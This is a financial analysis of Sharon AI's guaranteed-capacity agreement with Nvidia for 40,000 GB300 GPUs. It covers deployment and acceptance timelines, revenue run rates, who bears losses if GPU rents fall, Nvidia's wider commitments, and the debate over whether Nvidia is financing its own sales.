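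Prepayments from such customers can also help pay for the machines. According to MarketBeat, Sharon AI funded its earlier contracts with these deposits, equity and the Oaktree notes. By the end of September it had taken about $0.8 billion in deposits, according to Sean. These are typically held in escrow (with a third party) until the customer accepts the cluster. Sharon AI can't pay suppliers with money in escrow, but the deposits reassure lenders that the customer is serious. Neither Nvidia nor Sharon AI has announced a deposit from Nvidia, so the Nvidia project may need more of Sharon AI's own cash at the start than an ordinary contract would.

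The guarantee probably adds most when the customer is a young company that a lender wouldn't trust to pay for five years. Without the guarantee, the lender would have to ignore most of that company's contract and rely on what the GPUs might rent for if the company failed, as in the cautious case above. Nvidia's guaranteed price means the lender gets paid whatever happens to the customer, so Sharon AI can serve such companies and still get its loan.

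The guarantee also lets Sharon AI order on a larger scale. Its prospective customers for the Nvidia-backed GPUs were asking for about 5,000 each, so it would otherwise have needed eight such contracts, signed at about the same time, to justify an order for 40,000. With the guarantee, it can order them all without first assembling enough customers, and look for customers while it waits for delivery. Individual clusters don't arrive any sooner. Sharon AI expected to start billing ESDS within about six months of signing, whereas it signed with Nvidia in June 2026 and will deploy those GPUs over the first half of 2027.

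The benefit to Sharon AI's cost of capital is less certain. The company sold shares and convertible notes on much better terms in June than in April, but its one large GPU-backed loan since then was expensive. A loan of more than $1 billion at about 7%, secured on the Nvidia project, would be good evidence that lenders value the guarantee as Manning says they do.

Nvidia may also have given Sharon AI more GPUs than it could otherwise have obtained. Manning told analysts that access to GPUs was one of the tightest constraints in the market and that the agreement made supply more certain. Sharon AI was already a certified Nvidia partner and had obtained B300s for ESDS and others, so it didn't need the guarantee to get several thousand at a time. But an order for 40,000 is about five times the size of the ESDS order. In a year when Nvidia couldn't supply everyone, a company with so little revenue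 would probably have struggled to get that many, even with the cash.

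## From delivery to billing: installation, acceptance and resale

By late 2026 Sharon AI had bought many more GPUs than it was billing for, and it had probably not yet put any of the 40,000 Nvidia-backed ones into service. Its third-quarter revenue was $9.9 million, and at the end of the quarter it had $1.39 billion of equipment and construction in progress, which earns nothing until a customer has tested a cluster and agreed to start paying.

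### From purchase order to first bill

In the example timetable from Sharon AI's August call, the machines arrive after three to four months, the company makes its final payment to suppliers on arrival, and billing starts in month five.

Because of this order of payments, a delay costs more the later it comes. If a supplier ships late, Sharon AI may owe rent on an empty hall, but it hasn't yet made its final payment for the machines. It has paid for everything if the machines arrive on time and then sit idle. If 10,000 GB300s, a quarter of the Nvidia project, sat idle, interest would come to about $2.6 million a month, assuming the price of $70,000 each estimated earlier, with 63% of it borrowed at 7%. A quarter of the project's assumed rent would add $3.1 million a month. Sharon AI would also miss out on about $17 million a month in revenue, even at Nvidia's guaranteed price.

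Sharon AI's actual contracts have mostly taken longer than the example:

| Contract | Signed or announced (2026) | Start date first given | Latest position | Months from signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESDS, $1.25bn | March | Third quarter of 2026 | Probably December or January | 9 to 10 |
| Global technology company, $950m, first phase | May | End of September | Accepted in August | 3 |
| Same customer, later phases | May | End of December | Probably December or January | 7 to 8 |
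| Global AI platform, $373m | August | First quarter of 2027 | Not yet due | 5 to 8 |
| Nvidia, 40,000 GB300s | June | First half of 2027 | Not yet due | 7 to 12 |

The first phase for the technology company took less time than hardware delivery alone should take, so Sharon AI had presumably ordered the machines before announcing the contract or found a supplier with stock. *Sharon AI signs USD $373 million cloud deal in Australia* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the AI platform's start date, which would fit the five-month example if billing began early in the quarter. The ESDS cluster, at about 8,200 GPUs, is the largest of the ordinary ones whose size is known and also the slowest.

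### What the customer tests

The August acceptance covered the first phase of the $950 million contract. In Sharon AI's *SharonAI Announces Delivery And Customer Acceptance Of An Initial AI Cloud Deployment*, Manning said such a project depends on the data centre, computing, storage, networking and "customer integration" coming together. The announcement doesn't list the tests, but acceptance tests for AI clusters usually go roughly as follows.

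1. Engineers run every GPU at full load for hours or days, because faulty parts tend to fail early. They also check that the cooling copes.
2. They measure how fast the GPUs exchange data. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they all have to swap results after each step, so a single slow cable can hold up the whole cluster.
3. They check how quickly the storage system can feed data to the GPUs and save copies of a half-trained model.
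4. The customer connects its own software and runs a job like the ones it means to run later.

Larger clusters are less likely to pass such a test. If each GPU had a 99.9% chance of running for three days without failing, a cluster of 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of finishing without a failure, and a cluster of 8,200 would have almost no chance. A workable contract therefore has to specify how many failures the customer will tolerate, how fast Sharon AI must replace a part, and whether the test then restarts. Handing over a large cluster in blocks also helps, because a fault in one block doesn't delay billing for the rest.

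### Why the deposits stay locked

A customer who prepays takes a risk on Sharon AI, which had almost no revenue until recently. If Sharon AI spent the money and failed before delivery, the customer could have to share whatever was left with other creditors. Escrow prevents this. If none of the roughly $0.8 billion in deposits came from Nvidia, the deposits equal about 17% of the value of the other contracts, or ten months' rent on a five-year term.

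This is hard to reconcile with Manning's account that the prepayment reduces Sharon AI's upfront spending on hardware, because Sharon AI can't use cash that is still in escrow. Sharon AI may receive part of each deposit directly and the rest on acceptance, which would be consistent with the $144 million of customers' deposits in its cash flow for the first half of the year. But any money held in escrow arrives after the final payment to suppliers, so Sharon AI has to cover the gap from its own funds or borrow.

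Acceptance releases the cash, but the AI cloud records it as revenue only as it makes the capacity available. *Neoclouds owe their customers years of compute*, a post by the billing software company Solvimon, gives the example of a customer who pays $12 million in advance for a year of capacity. The AI cloud records $1 million of revenue each month and shows the remainder as a liability, because it still owes the customer that computing. Sharon AI could therefore report a large cash inflow in the quarter when ESDS accepts its cluster, but only about $21 million of revenue for each full month of service.

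### Results since August

Third-quarter revenue was about five times the second quarter's $1.9 million, as reported in Quartr's *SharonAI (SHAZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). The net loss was $43.8 million, according to Sean, who takes these figures from the company's filings. In September the company's run rate (its latest revenue expressed as an annual amount) was $50 million, and the company was aiming for $400 million to $450 million in January 2027.

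A run rate of $50 million means about $4.2 million for September, which leaves $5.7 million for July and August. That is plausible if the cluster handed over in August began billing early that month.

They also help show how many GPUs were in service, which Sharon AI doesn't report directly. At the prices ESDS and the AI platform agreed to, $50 million a year would rent roughly 1,400 to 1,600 GPUs. Sharon AI had $89 million of technology equipment in service at the end of September, enough for about 1,300 GPUs at $70,000 each. So the number in service was probably around 1,500. The January target implies 11,000 to 15,000 GPUs.

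Sean writes that the jump in January depends on two clusters passing acceptance, one in December and one in January. They are probably the ESDS cluster, which would add $250 million a year, and the rest of the $950 million contract. The technology company will pay about $190 million a year in all, and its first phase seems to account for about $40 million of that already, so the rest would add $150 million. With the existing $50 million, the total would be $450 million a year, the top of the target range.

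The capacity figures also suggest this. Sharon AI expects to be billing for 30 megawatts from January, which matches what it had under contract in mid-June, excluding Nvidia's 72 megawatts. So by January it hopes to be earning from all the other capacity it had signed by the time of the Nvidia deal, but not from any it has signed since.

In May, Sharon AI (2026) expected a run rate of at least $470 million by the end of 2026. The new target is 4% to 15% lower and a month later. Most of the delay is in the ESDS contract. When it signed the contract in March, Sharon AI expected revenue in the third quarter, and Barchart's *sharonai holdings inc class a common stock q1 earnings call highlights* reported in May that Manning expected it in September. On the August call, an analyst asked what might delay the 16 September start date he recalled. Manning said the hardware would be turning on around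 the end of the quarter and revenue would grow in the next one. A run rate of $50 million in September rules out full billing for ESDS, which alone would bring in five times as much.

The $950 million contract has gone better, as the customer accepted the first phase early. Sharon AI originally expected the contract to produce revenue in two steps, by the end of September and the end of December.

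Fourth-quarter revenue will show whether the December cluster was on time. Revenue should be about $13 million if no new billing started by year-end, and closer to $23 million if billing for ESDS started in mid-December. Neither would match the "very solid" fourth quarter that Manning predicted in August, though the higher figure would at least show that the largest ordinary cluster works.

ESDS also may not take up the whole contract. Bleecker Street Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when a share price falls), argues that the contract "cannot perform." It says ESDS promotes itself as keeping data in India and serves more than 400 banks, some of which must follow rules on storing data there. It also says ESDS's largest customer was Russia's Gazprombank, which is under American and Australian sanctions and provided about 20% of ESDS's revenue in the 2025 financial year.

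The point about Indian data is not very strong, because ESDS could rent the Australian GPUs to customers who don't have to keep their data in India. The sanctions are more worrying. An American chip supplier, a bank providing security for ESDS or a lender to Sharon AI might refuse to be involved, or ask for assurances that take months. ESDS would supply 56% to 63% of the January run rate, so much depends on this one customer. If ESDS accepts the cluster and then pays for a few months, that would answer most of Bleecker Street's case.

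### The 40,000 supported GPUs

Sharon AI plans to deploy the Nvidia-backed GPUs over the first half of 2027. The January target of 30 megawatts appears to include none of them, because other customers account for all of that capacity. News that Sharon AI has installed some GB300s would not show that the Nvidia-backed GPUs are in place, since the company also planned to deploy GB300s in late 2026, before the Nvidia project was due to begin.

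Sharon AI would have to add GPUs much faster than it has so far to reach the 64,000 it was targeting in August for mid-2027. Starting from about 13,000 in January, it would need some 8,500 more a month, several times the total it had in service in September. It may have started paying for them. At $70,000 each, the $1.39 billion in progress at the end of September would buy about 20,000 GPUs, several thousand more than the January clusters seem to need. The extra money could equally be for the AI lab in New Zealand or deposits on machines still to come.

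Sharon AI hadn't named a customer for any of the supported GPUs when Manning spoke in August. He said talks were well advanced and that customers wanted "hundreds of thousands" of GB300s from this programme alone. In a shortage, a company that needs 5,000 GPUs will ask every supplier it can find, and each supplier will count the same 5,000, so his figure isn't reliable evidence that demand is several times the available capacity.

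Sharon AI's contract totals for November suggest that no large resale had gone through by then. Since August, total contract value had risen by about $0.8 billion and contracted capacity by 9 megawatts. Over five years, that is roughly $18 million per megawatt a year, close to what Sharon AI's other ordinary customers pay, so the new capacity accounts for the whole increase in value. A resale of supported GPUs would have raised the contract value without adding capacity, because Nvidia's 72 megawatts were already included.

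Manning described the prospective customers as model builders and inference providers. He wanted to put most of the GPUs on a mix of three- to five-year contracts, preferring customers likely to grow. A small part would go to the spot market, where customers rent for short periods at the current price. He was interested in customers who want 500 or 1,000 GPUs as well as those who want 5,000. Smaller customers spread the risk, but dividing 40,000 GPUs into clusters of 1,000 requires forty contracts and rounds of testing, compared with eight for clusters of 5,000.

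If half the GPUs were rented for three years and half for five, customers would cover about 70% of the GPU-hours Nvidia has guaranteed, assuming the average GPU runs for 5.75 years. Starting in 2030, Sharon AI would have to find new customers for the remaining hours or leave them to Nvidia.

Manning thinks many customers will renew, partly because moving large amounts of data to another cloud is difficult. At the standard three petabytes of storage per 1,000 GPUs, a customer with 5,000 GPUs would have up to 15 petabytes to move. That takes about two weeks over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, or about six and a half weeks at the ten petabytes per 1,000 GPUs that the AI lab asked for. A customer paying $175 million a year for its GPUs would put up with that for a modestly lower price elsewhere. Manning's other argument, that a customer who leaves has to wait months for new hardware,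 is stronger, but it holds only while GPUs are scarce.

The guarantee reduces what Sharon AI loses if a customer is slow to accept. Nvidia is the customer under the main contract, so it presumably accepts each phase first and starts paying the guaranteed price. A startup that then rents 5,000 of those GPUs will want to run its own tests, but Sharon AI would still receive Nvidia's payments during that time. At a resale price of $4.00 and a 25% share for Nvidia, a month's delay would cost Sharon AI about $4.6 million, compared with $14.6 million for 5,000 GPUs without the guarantee.

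The startup may gain more from this than Sharon AI does. NVIDIA says customers can get computing power without waiting for someone to find a site, arrange power, build the hall and get the hardware working. A customer who signs in spring 2027, when many of the machines should already be in place, might wait a few weeks, but one who signed in August 2026 would have waited at least as long as under an ordinary contract.

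### Firmus at Batam

Firmus has more experience than Sharon AI in getting large clusters into service. Its Melbourne hall was running by November. If the 18,400 GB300s in its March contract went there and were all working, Firmus had about 20,000 GPUs in service, including an estimated 2,000 in Singapore. It would also have taken at most eight months to go from contract to operation with more than twice as many GPUs as the ESDS cluster has. Neither the Melbourne site nor the Singapore site is part of the revenue-sharing arrangement.

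In June, Firmus named no tenants for Batam and planned to bring the first phase online in the first quarter of 2027. Four events would show that the plan is on course: DayOne hands over a finished hall, the state electricity company connects it, Firmus installs the first racks, and a tenant (or Nvidia) accepts them. But "online" could mean only that the hall has power, and a ceremony at the site might mark only the start of construction.

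On Sharon AI's timetable, a cluster that starts billing at the end of March 2027 must have its hardware ordered by about the beginning of November 2026. Firmus may well have met that date, as its accounts already included the $8.3 billion commitment to buy chips. But in November it was still discussing the loans and bonds that would pay for most of the first GB300s. If its suppliers also want their final payment on delivery, Firmus has to complete that financing by early 2027, or use shareholders' money in the meantime, to avoid delaying the campus.

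### How delays show in the accounts

Sharon AI said that by November its contracted sites had power and the remaining step was customer approval. Late hardware may still have caused the delay originally, since customers can't test machines until they have been delivered and installed.

Customers can also cause delays. IREN, another AI cloud, had expected to reach more than $4 billion in annual run-rate revenue by the end of 2026. In November it pushed that back to January 2027, or the end of February at the latest, because Microsoft had asked for changes to the network design, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026). IREN said the extra cost was trivial and that it would owe no penalty.

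Each kind of trouble leaves a different trace:

| Problem | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Late hardware | Advance payments to suppliers stay high, while equipment on site barely grows |
| Late power or building work | Rent begins, or the landlord changes its handover date, with no new equipment in service |
| Slow or failed acceptance | Construction in progress stays high and deposits remain in escrow |
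| Too many breakdowns | Revenue falls short of the contract rate, although the number of GPUs in service hasn't changed |
| Late phases of the Nvidia project | The stated value of Nvidia's contract falls, although Nvidia hasn't withdrawn |

A large amount of construction in progress is normal for a company growing this quickly, but it is a warning sign if the same machines are still in that category two quarters later. When ESDS accepts its cluster, about $575 million should move from construction in progress to equipment in service. If Sharon AI's year-end accounts don't show that transfer, the cluster was late again.

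Breakdowns are harder to see from outside. Nvidia sells the GB300 in racks of 72 GPUs, so the full project would have about 556 racks. If six racks were out of service all year, availability would fall by about one percentage point. If Nvidia cut its payments proportionally, they would fall by only $2 million a quarter from $203 million, too little to notice in the accounts. Outsiders would probably learn of a problem only if it was bad enough for Nvidia to use its stronger rights under the contract.

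Because the Nvidia contract has a fixed end date, Sharon AI would permanently lose about $51 million if the last 10,000 supported GPUs were three months late. That is 1% of the $4.88 billion contract, and it could be hidden by rounding in the company's $9.6 billion total. According to IT Brief Australia, that total is an estimate, so the company ought to lower it when a phase slips. The Nvidia contract's value and the date each phase starts billing are therefore more useful to follow than the total.

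Delays at Firmus would take longer to become public. It is a private company whose financial year ends in June, so problems at Batam in early 2027 might not appear in its accounts until the second half of the year. Anyone buying its bonds before then would benefit from asking for monthly figures on GPUs delivered, accepted and billed.

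## Who bears the loss if demand for GPUs falls

If GPU rents fall, Sharon AI's shareholders take most of the loss on its Nvidia-backed GPUs until rents reach the guaranteed price, and Nvidia takes all of the loss below that. Lenders should still be repaid, provided Sharon AI keeps the machines running. If it doesn't, Nvidia may be free to stop paying, which would leave the lenders with used GPUs in a weak market. Firmus's losses at Batam would probably follow the same order, but the company hasn't disclosed the price at which Nvidia's payments would start.

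### A fall in rents at Sharon AI

The table shows who gets what from a year's rent on all 40,000 GPUs. It uses a 25% share for Nvidia and the running costs ($250 million) and debt payments ($433 million) assumed earlier.

| Market rent per GPU-hour | Nvidia | Lenders | Left for Sharon AI's shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | +$147m | $433m | $571m |
| $3.00 | +$60m | $433m | $309m |
| $2.32 | $0 | $433m | $130m |
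| $1.50 | −$287m | $433m | $130m |

If rents fall from $4.00 to $2.32, shareholders lose $441 million a year, or 77% of what they were getting. They lose nothing more if rents fall further. If Sharon AI had instead bought the GPUs outright with the cautious lender's smaller loan, it would be about $92 million a year short of its debt payments with rents at $1.50 and a fifth of the GPUs idle.

Fixed-price contracts delay these losses, because a customer with a five-year contract at $4.00 still owes $4.00 when the market price is $1.50. But a large gap gives the customer a reason to renegotiate or stop paying. At a market price of $1.50, ESDS would overpay by about $142 million a year on its ordinary contract with Sharon AI, slightly more than its $140 million in bank-backed security. Nvidia doesn't guarantee that contract, so a slump could hurt Sharon AI's shareholders more through customers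 outside the Nvidia project than through the project itself.

Holders of Sharon AI's $1.05 billion of convertible notes are also exposed. If the share price collapses, they will want repayment in cash instead of shares. The $130 million a year left over from the Nvidia project would cover the notes' $54 million of annual interest but leave only about $76 million a year to repay the principal.

Sharon AI's landlords get paid as long as it is solvent, since the GPUs earn nothing without a data hall. If Sharon AI fails, the landlords have to find another tenant when AI clouds in general are cutting back. Nvidia guarantees some AI clouds' leases, but probably not those of Sharon AI or Firmus. The most it could owe on such guarantees was $3.53 billion in both January and July 2026, so it seems to have added little or nothing to them when it signed with the two companies.

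### What the guarantee could cost Nvidia

Nvidia's cost depends on how fast rents fall. Suppose rents start at $4.00, customers always pay the current market rent, and Nvidia can pass on any capacity it has to buy at that rent. Over six years, Sharon AI's deal would then work out as follows for Nvidia:

| Yearly fall in rents | First year below $2.32 | Revenue share | Cost of guarantee | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
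| 15% | Fifth | $0.30bn | $0.27bn | +$0.03bn |
| 25% | Third | $0.21bn | $1.10bn | −$0.89bn |
| 35% | Third | $0.17bn | $1.86bn | −$1.69bn |

Nvidia also makes a profit on the hardware. If $2 billion of Sharon AI's $2.8 billion goes to Nvidia (a guess), its gross margin of about 75% gives it a gross profit of $1.5 billion. This would cover the loss if rents fell by 25% a year, but not if they fell by 35%. If nobody wanted the GPUs at any price, Nvidia would use up the profit in less than two years. A guaranteed price that declined over time would reduce Nvidia's losses, because it would fall along with the market.

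Nvidia can also use the GPUs for its own research. In its SEC filing for the quarter ended 26 July 2026, Nvidia reported separate commitments of $29 billion for cloud computing to develop its own AI models and vehicle software. These commitments fall from $8 billion in fiscal 2028, which starts on 1 February 2027, to $4 billion in fiscal 2031. Nvidia could therefore move some of that work onto supported capacity in the later years, when rents are most likely to be low.

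The filing leaves open whether Nvidia's commitment to Sharon AI comes back if another customer rents the GPUs and then fails. Nvidia wrote that AI clouds can "unilaterally stop providing" capacity to it and sell to others at better rates, and that its commitment decreases as others use the capacity. If the commitment decreases only by the hours a customer has used, it should still cover the remaining hours. But if Sharon AI permanently gives up the guarantee on a GPU when it rents it to another customer, it would have no protection if that customer failed. If a startup rented 5,000 GPUs and failed with four years of the guarantee left, the difference would be about $406 million of guaranteed revenue. Lenders would presumably insist on the commitment coming back, or else ask for a say in which customers Sharon AI accepts.

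### If the AI cloud fails to deliver

Sharon AI's contract has availability thresholds and termination terms, so lenders still depend on how well the company operates. If Sharon AI failed two years after borrowing $1.78 billion and Nvidia ended the contract, the lenders would still be owed about $1.14 billion. To recover that by selling the GPUs, they would need to get around $28,000 apiece, or 41% of the original cost, and buyers may be scarce. If another operator took over and rented out every GPU at $1.50 an hour, the lenders would get at most $276 million of the $433 million due each year. They could avoid most of this loss if Nvidia agreed in advance to keep paying a replacement operator.

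Weak demand also makes operating failures more likely, because a company short of cash may put off repairs or lose engineers and then miss its thresholds. Nvidia would have little financial reason to overlook the breach, since ending the contract would save it $287 million a year at a rent of $1.50. When rents are high, ending the contract would mean losing its revenue share. Nvidia might also be lenient because lenders would trust its other guarantees less if it escaped this one on a technicality. But a lender should assume that Nvidia will use the termination terms.

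Less is known about Firmus's deal for Batam. Nvidia's filing describes its agreements with AI clouds in general, so Firmus can probably also take back capacity to sell to others, and probably loses Nvidia's payments if it can't supply working GPUs. Nvidia's commitments typically last six years, so the last two years of the partnership, which runs through 2034, may have no guaranteed price. A late building, a missing power connection or a new US export rule could stop Firmus from delivering, and Nvidia may owe nothing on GPUs that never start running. But Nvidia would also lose money on its Firmus shares, so it has more reason to rescue Firmus than Sharon AI.

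### Nvidia's commitments in its accounts

Nvidia's filing for the July quarter lists several kinds of support for customers and for its own computing:

| Commitment | Maximum | Length | Accounting treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AI clouds | $36bn | Typically 6 years | Listed as a future commitment |
| Cloud computing for Nvidia's own research | $29bn | Mostly to fiscal 2031 | Listed as a future commitment |
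| Data centre leases to pass on to others | $20bn | About 15 years | Listed as a future commitment |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | $3.5bn | 5 to 7 years | Credit derivatives, at fair value |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio site | $105bn | 20 years for each phase | Listed as a guarantee; signed in August |

The $36 billion covers Sharon AI, Firmus and others in the new programme. The AI clouds haven't yet supplied the computing, so the sum isn't a debt on Nvidia's balance sheet. Nvidia will presumably record the cost year by year as they supply it. It expected almost none of the money to fall due before February 2027, and no more than $8 billion in any later fiscal year up to 2031. By comparison, all of Nvidia's multi-year cloud service agreements totalled $26 billion, according to Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's commentary from November 2025.

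According to commentary by Kress that Jon Peddie Research reproduced, Nvidia records revenue from the hardware sale up front, and its share of the rent comes later and only "where certain criteria are met". Nvidia therefore reports a profit early, while most of the possible losses come years later.

Under the lease guarantees, by contrast, Nvidia pays only if an AI cloud defaults. Each quarter, Nvidia estimates the guarantees' value and records any change under other income. So far it has called their value insignificant. The AI clouds have put $712 million in escrow to cover part of the risk.

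Much of the $25 billion to $30 billion that Firmus forecasts from committed customers probably comes from tenants rather than Nvidia's guarantee, unless Nvidia has yet to sign for the later phases. Excluding Sharon AI's $4.88 billion, Nvidia's commitments to AI clouds came to about $31 billion in July. If Nvidia had guaranteed Firmus's whole forecast, that guarantee would account for 80% to 96% of the $31 billion, leaving very little for the many other AI clouds that Nishball and colleagues say had similar backing.

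Nvidia has taken on more obligations since July. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. Much of this is for memory chips and manufacturing rather than guarantees to AI clouds.

Nvidia can easily afford the AI cloud programme at its current profit. It reported net income of $65.3 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, so the full $36 billion is about seven weeks' profit. A slump would reduce that profit just as the payments came due, but Nvidia could still pay $8 billion a year unless it shrank enormously.

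### CoreWeave and Ohio

In 2025, Nvidia protected CoreWeave, a large AI cloud, against the same risk by promising to buy its unsold capacity, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. Nvidia doesn't appear to have taken a share of CoreWeave's rental revenue in return, although as a shareholder it gained if CoreWeave did well. Under the newer model, Sharon AI has to share its incremental revenue with Nvidia. Sharon AI's guarantee is also much larger for its size. It is worth more than three-quarters as much as CoreWeave's, but Sharon AI had $1.9 million of revenue in the quarter when it signed.

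Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI in Ohio is almost three times the size of the whole AI cloud programme. Rooprai and Bautzer report in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data* that OpenAI will lease the site for 20 years from SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia covers the gap between a guaranteed minimum value and what the owner can recover by re-leasing or selling the site. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases, starting in fiscal 2029, and ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

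Sharon AI's guarantee is much smaller in total but larger per megawatt, at about $68 million compared with $25 million in Ohio, because it covers the rent on working GPUs and not just part of the payments for a building and its electricity. It also applies whenever demand is weak, even if no customer has defaulted. In return for the Ohio guarantee, Nvidia gets a site that will use its hardware almost exclusively, but no announced share of revenue.

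### Is Nvidia financing its own sales?

Critics object that Nvidia is helping to create demand for its own chips. If Sharon AI could not have raised the money for 40,000 GPUs without Nvidia's promise, part of Nvidia's revenue depends on a risk that Nvidia itself has taken. Nvidia's sales would then look stronger than demand from the chips' end users.

Danni Hewson, head of financial analysis at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Reuters that investors were right to worry about "a never-ending loop of AI deals". Hewson also thought some circularity was inevitable with so few companies in the field, and that the real test was whether the investments earn decent returns. Fortune (2026) also reported unease in the markets, citing Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial on the reaction in July to reports that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the Ohio site. In August, Nvidia signed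 for less than half that amount.

The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, has a different worry. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data centre products in the October quarter while developing chips of their own. AI clouds and AI labs, which Tunguz says make no competing chips, bought $47.5 billion but need Nvidia's financial help. Tunguz thinks Nvidia is now giving them too little. (The $47.5 billion category also includes industrial companies and other enterprises, so it overstates how much AI clouds buy.)

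In August, Tunguz pointed to signs of strain. Nvidia's customers were taking 60 days to pay instead of 45, they owed it $63 billion, and it held $101 billion of shares in its customers. The slower payments are weak evidence about companies like Sharon AI, because Nvidia says it gives longer payment terms to customers with investment-grade credit. The shareholdings are better evidence for the critics, because an AI startup can use Nvidia's investment to rent Nvidia's chips from an AI cloud that Nvidia also supports.

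The usual historical comparison is with telecoms. Around 2000, equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to young phone companies so they could buy more equipment. Lucent had committed about $8 billion to customer financing, roughly a quarter of its annual revenue. When funding became scarce, many of these customers failed. The equipment makers lost both sales and the money they had lent, and second-hand equipment from bankrupt customers then competed with their new products.

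Nvidia's commitments to AI clouds are about 8% of its annualized October-quarter revenue. Including the leases it plans to pass on and all its guarantees, the figure is about 36%, which is higher than Lucent's. But Lucent's risk was that its loans might not be repaid, whereas Nvidia is paid upfront for Sharon AI's hardware and receives computing time for anything it pays later. Nvidia's obligations are also spread over many years, and it is far more profitable than Lucent was. A slump would still bring back the problem of second-hand equipment, since cheap rentals of old GPUs would make new ones harder to sell.

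Outside lenders put up the money, but their willingness to lend is weak evidence of demand, because the guarantee lets them worry much less about whether anyone will rent the GPUs. They do still have to judge whether Sharon AI can install and run 40,000 of them. Kress said that "independent capital" assesses every deal on its merits, and that Nvidia's hardware is "fungible and durable", so another customer can use it if the first one drops out.

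The same defenders argue that real customers are waiting. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, also denied that the Ohio deal was circular, saying it secured sites that OpenAI could upgrade with each new generation of chips. Sharon AI has signed billions of dollars of contracts without Nvidia's backing, at prices well above $2.32, which is good evidence of outside demand for its GPUs in general. But it had named no customer for the supported GPUs by August, and its November totals suggest no large resale of them. Some outside demand also comes from companies that Nvidia backs. OpenAI, for example, is Firmus's customer in Malaysia and has Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio.

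Scarcity is a limited defence of Nvidia's guarantee to Sharon AI, because the GPU shortage could end well before the guarantee does, in about 2033. GPUs are scarce in 2026, and Nvidia reported supply constraints in its July-quarter filing. But it also raised its commitments to suppliers from $119 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter, much of it for delivery in the next few years. And if every GPU would sell anyway, Nvidia doesn't need to guarantee anyone's revenue. A better argument for the guarantee is that it spreads Nvidia's sales beyond the hyperscalers, who may buy fewer of its chips once their own are ready.

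Nvidia bears the risk that rents will fall below the guaranteed price, although the guarantee costs it nothing while customers pay more than that. From $4.00, rents would have to fall by 42% before Nvidia had to pay. If they fell by a quarter each year, they would reach the guaranteed price in the third year. Whether Nvidia has charged enough for that risk depends on its undisclosed revenue share and on whether the guaranteed price declines.

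The circularity objection therefore has some merit, but it doesn't show that end demand isn't real. Sales of supported GPUs to outside customers at $3 or more, on contracts longer than a year, would remove much of the basis for it. If Nvidia used most of the capacity, the critics would have been largely right about this programme.

### Depending on one company

Nvidia is a supplier, guarantor and revenue partner to both Sharon AI and Firmus. It owns shares in Firmus but doesn't appear to own any in Sharon AI. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave and the AI cloud Nebius, so it has a financial interest in several companies that compete with Sharon AI for customers and chips.

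Nvidia's roles can conflict. An AI cloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips may hesitate to dispute an availability penalty or how incremental revenue is calculated. It may also hesitate to buy a rival's chips, even if no contract forbids it. Sharon AI has little bargaining power in such a dispute because it could not easily replace Nvidia in any of these roles, while losing Sharon AI's business would barely affect Nvidia.

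In a slump, Nvidia could become a competitor. At Sharon AI's guaranteed price, $36 billion pays for nearly 300,000 GPUs for six years. If customers disappeared and Nvidia had to take most of that capacity, it might offer some of it cheaply and push rents down further. The guarantee would protect Sharon AI's supported GPUs from the lower rents, but not the rest of its business.

Nvidia's reporting and audit rights are another concern because they let it see what Sharon AI's customers pay. If Nvidia's other contracts include similar terms, it can see prices at many competing AI clouds, which few other companies can do. That would help it decide how much to charge those clouds for new hardware and which of them to support.

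France's competition authority expressed concern in a June 2024 opinion on generative AI about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave and the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software. The opinion came two years before Nvidia's revenue-sharing programme and didn't find that Nvidia had broken the law. No competition authority appears to have published a view on revenue sharing, which gives Nvidia an interest in AI clouds' prices even if it owns no shares in them.
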